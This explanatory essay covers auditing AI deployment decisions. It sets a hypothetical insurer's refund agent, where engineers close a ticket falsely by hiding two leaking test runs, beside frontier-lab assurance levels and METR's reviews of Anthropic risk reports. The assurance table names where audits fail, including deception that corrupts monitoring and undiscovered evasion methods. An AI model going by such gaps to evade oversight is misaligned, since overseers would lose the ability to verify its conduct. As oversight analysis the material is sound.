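An auditor can check whether a launch decision followed procedure and whether the safeguards were adequate, and the two answers can differ. The six waivers that NASA's booster manager signed before the Challenger accident followed the agency's rules, so an audit of procedure would have passed them. At the US Office of Personnel Management, auditors found that every safeguard they tested for a cloud service was adequate, but that a new approver had not signed the service's authorisation.

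Most audits check only whether a launch decision followed procedure. The auditor compares a written rule with a record of what was done, and two competent auditors will usually agree on the result. Judging whether the decision was sound requires enough technical knowledge to recognize that a test was too easy or a risk estimate too low, often without an agreed standard for either. It can also compromise the auditor's independence, because an auditor who endorsed the launch would be reviewing their own advice in a later audit.

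Whether a leak occurs in the three months to 30 May wouldn't prove whether the launch was wise either. On management's pessimistic assumptions, the agent had a 12 percent chance of at least one leak by that date.

### The decision record

Both kinds of audit depend on the records the insurer kept. The decision record is the file that shows who decided what, on what evidence and over whose objections.

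| Contents | For the refund agent | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Agent 1.4, with the supplier's model version, the prompt, the settings and the agent's permissions | Whether customers got the system that the testers tested |
| Dated criteria | "No disclosure of customer data", fixed before testing | Whether anyone changed a criterion after seeing the results |
| Full results | Every test run, including the two leaks | Whether the team reported only its best run |
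| Waivers | None, because attachments were off | Whether the right people accepted each unmet criterion |
| Dissent | The security tester's objection, and management's reply | Whether the approvers saw the objection and answered it |
| Signatures | The heads of customer service and risk, with the date and time | Whether people with authority approved the launch before it happened |
| Proof of closure | Test results and sign-offs for each condition | Whether anyone did the promised work |

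The exact version is easy to get wrong. An engineer can change a sentence of the prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives with every email, without thinking of the result as a new version. The supplier might also update the model without changing its name. If the supplier offers a fixed version, the insurer can pay for it to avoid this. Otherwise, the insurer can regularly rerun a few hundred saved test emails to look for changes in behaviour.

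Staff should add to the record as events happen, in a system that keeps the old text when someone edits an entry. A file the team puts together in the week before an audit is much weaker evidence.

### Tracing one condition

The auditor picks ticket REF-102, the condition that kept attachments off until a repaired filter passed its tests. The auditor follows the condition from the signed approval through the ticket, the code change, the retest and the sign-off to the day attachments were turned back on.

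| Step | Genuine closure | False closure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2,995 new tests, no failures, due 16 May | The same |
| Ticket | The same wording and date as the approval | In April, someone shortened the condition to "deploy repaired filter" |
| Code change | The repaired filter is in version 1.6, which customers now use | The filter is there, but engineers also rewrote the prompt after testing version 1.5 |
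| Retest | One run on version 1.6, with attachments the engineers had never seen | Three runs on version 1.5. Two had a leak, and the ticket includes only the clean one |
| Sign-off | A security tester who did not work on the filter checked the results and signed on 14 May | The lead engineer closed the ticket, and the tester signed four minutes later |
| Attachments back on | 18 May, after the approver agreed | 11 May, before anyone had signed |

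A falsely closed ticket can still have a closing date before the deadline, a signature and a clean test report, so someone who opened only the ticket would pass it. The auditor can find the problem in the ticket's edit history, the testing system's list of all runs, and the log of changes to the live agent. Rerunning a sample of the tests on the live version also helps.

The two missing runs are the most serious finding. An agent right at the insurer's limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one run but a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three. The engineers may have an honest explanation, such as a repair after each leak. If so, the code history should contain those repairs.

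The auditor should also list every AI system that can currently pay out money and ask to see the approval for each, because starting from the approvals would miss any system that was launched without one.

The insurer's auditor can check all three of the agent's conditions, but a company with hundreds of conditions has to sample. If one closure in ten is false, a random sample of $n$ closures includes at least one false closure with probability

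$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If 10 percent of launch files are flawed, an auditor has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one flawed file in a random sample of 10, and a 95 percent chance in a sample of 29. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a team that chooses its own will probably offer its tidiest files.

All these checks could succeed even if the evidence was weak. If the 2,995 attachments came from 60 templates, the security tester's February objection would apply to them too. The auditor could test the evidence by paying outside testers to write new attacks. The auditor could also ask where management got its estimate of 10 attacks a week, and whether anyone had reason to doubt it at the time.

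### Certification and internal audit

A company may also point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to govern AI. A certified organisation must assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also check that a system meets the relevant requirements before deployment, but it writes many of those requirements itself. An outside body normally grants the certificate for three years and makes shorter checks each year.

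The certificate is a reasonable sign that a decision record exists, but it doesn't cover whether a model is safe or a launch is sound. The insurer could hold one and still approve any agent that passed 95 percent of its tests on average. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope, since it may cover only one department or product. They should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation uses and its reasons for leaving others out.

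The insurer's internal auditors can look more closely at a single launch. The risk team can't do this because it reviewed the agent before launch and its head was one of the two approvers. Internal auditors should have had no part in the decision, and they normally report to the board's audit committee rather than to the executives who wanted the launch. They may know little about language models, so they might need to borrow a specialist from outside the project.

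### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

SaferAI scored the frontier companies on what they promise in their safety frameworks. To find out what the companies actually do, outsiders need access to private information, and more access lets them be more certain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
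|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with test logs, decision records and interviews | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
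| 3. High | Years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors properly check launch decisions only from level 2 upwards. At level 2, they read release checklists and records of disputes, interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice, repeat some of the company's tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 2 conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". These checks mostly show whether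 the company followed its procedure, though repeating tests and attacking the safeguards also gives some evidence of whether the decision was sound. At level 3, auditors would review major launches while the company was deciding on them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, a level 2 audit a million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. Even the highest of these costs is small for a company seeking a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

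They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A finding about one model would not automatically carry over to the next.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has examined whether a developer's safety argument was sound. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

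Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR received the survey questions, Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR could also use answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would tick the same box as one who thought it was close to zero, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have established that the risk was very low.

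Anthropic contacted the five employees who had initially given higher answers to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

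METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but progress might speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments, even with people still choosing the direction. METR accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. An auditor who checked only procedure could have confirmed that Anthropic ran a survey and published a report without noticing how little the survey proved.

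The review had limits too. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it lacked the expertise to check whether automated AI research would give early warning of similar risks in biology or hacking. Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't use the veto or remove anything. The model was already in public use, so the review came too late to affect its launch.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

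METR got much deeper access later that year. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

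METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers with only the public version could not have known about this caveat, which matters because a doubling could meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

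In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Johnson reported that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also have evaluators at Anthropic.

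Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about deploying it and question employees directly. This could let them examine a launch before it happens. Accenture's work includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. But no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

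### Independence and competence

Under the sensible test of independence in Anthropic's October announcement, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has trouble meeting this test because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

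METR relies on donations and took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It has other ties to the industry, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and some would fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This last criticism is the strongest, because METR has acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions might affect METR's future access.

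An outside auditor can challenge a developer's assessment. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it disputed the company's view of whether its models had crossed a threshold. Both times, however, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable launch was unsafe.

Auditors who are both competent and independent are hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies or have friends there. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that access isn't enough without relevant expertise and repeatable tests. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss what the surrounding software allows an agent to do. A panel of AI specialists and experienced auditors from other industries might avoid more of these problems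 than any single organisation could.

### Confidentiality

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it, and details of training can help a competitor. Publishing training details could also have effects beyond one company's business, because a method that speeds up AI research could speed up the whole industry.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its autumn assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but outside readers must trust its judgment about that evidence. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

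Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings under the October terms, which is a clear improvement on the spring arrangement. It can still require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides whether a passage fits one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors can verify much now, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists could judge the risk for themselves. Publication would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

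If publishing the full text really is dangerous, someone outside the company should still see it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full assessment. Anthropic would have less control over what outsiders learn if a body with no stake in the launch settled disputes about redactions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, since it can already request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not requested one of the August report when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.
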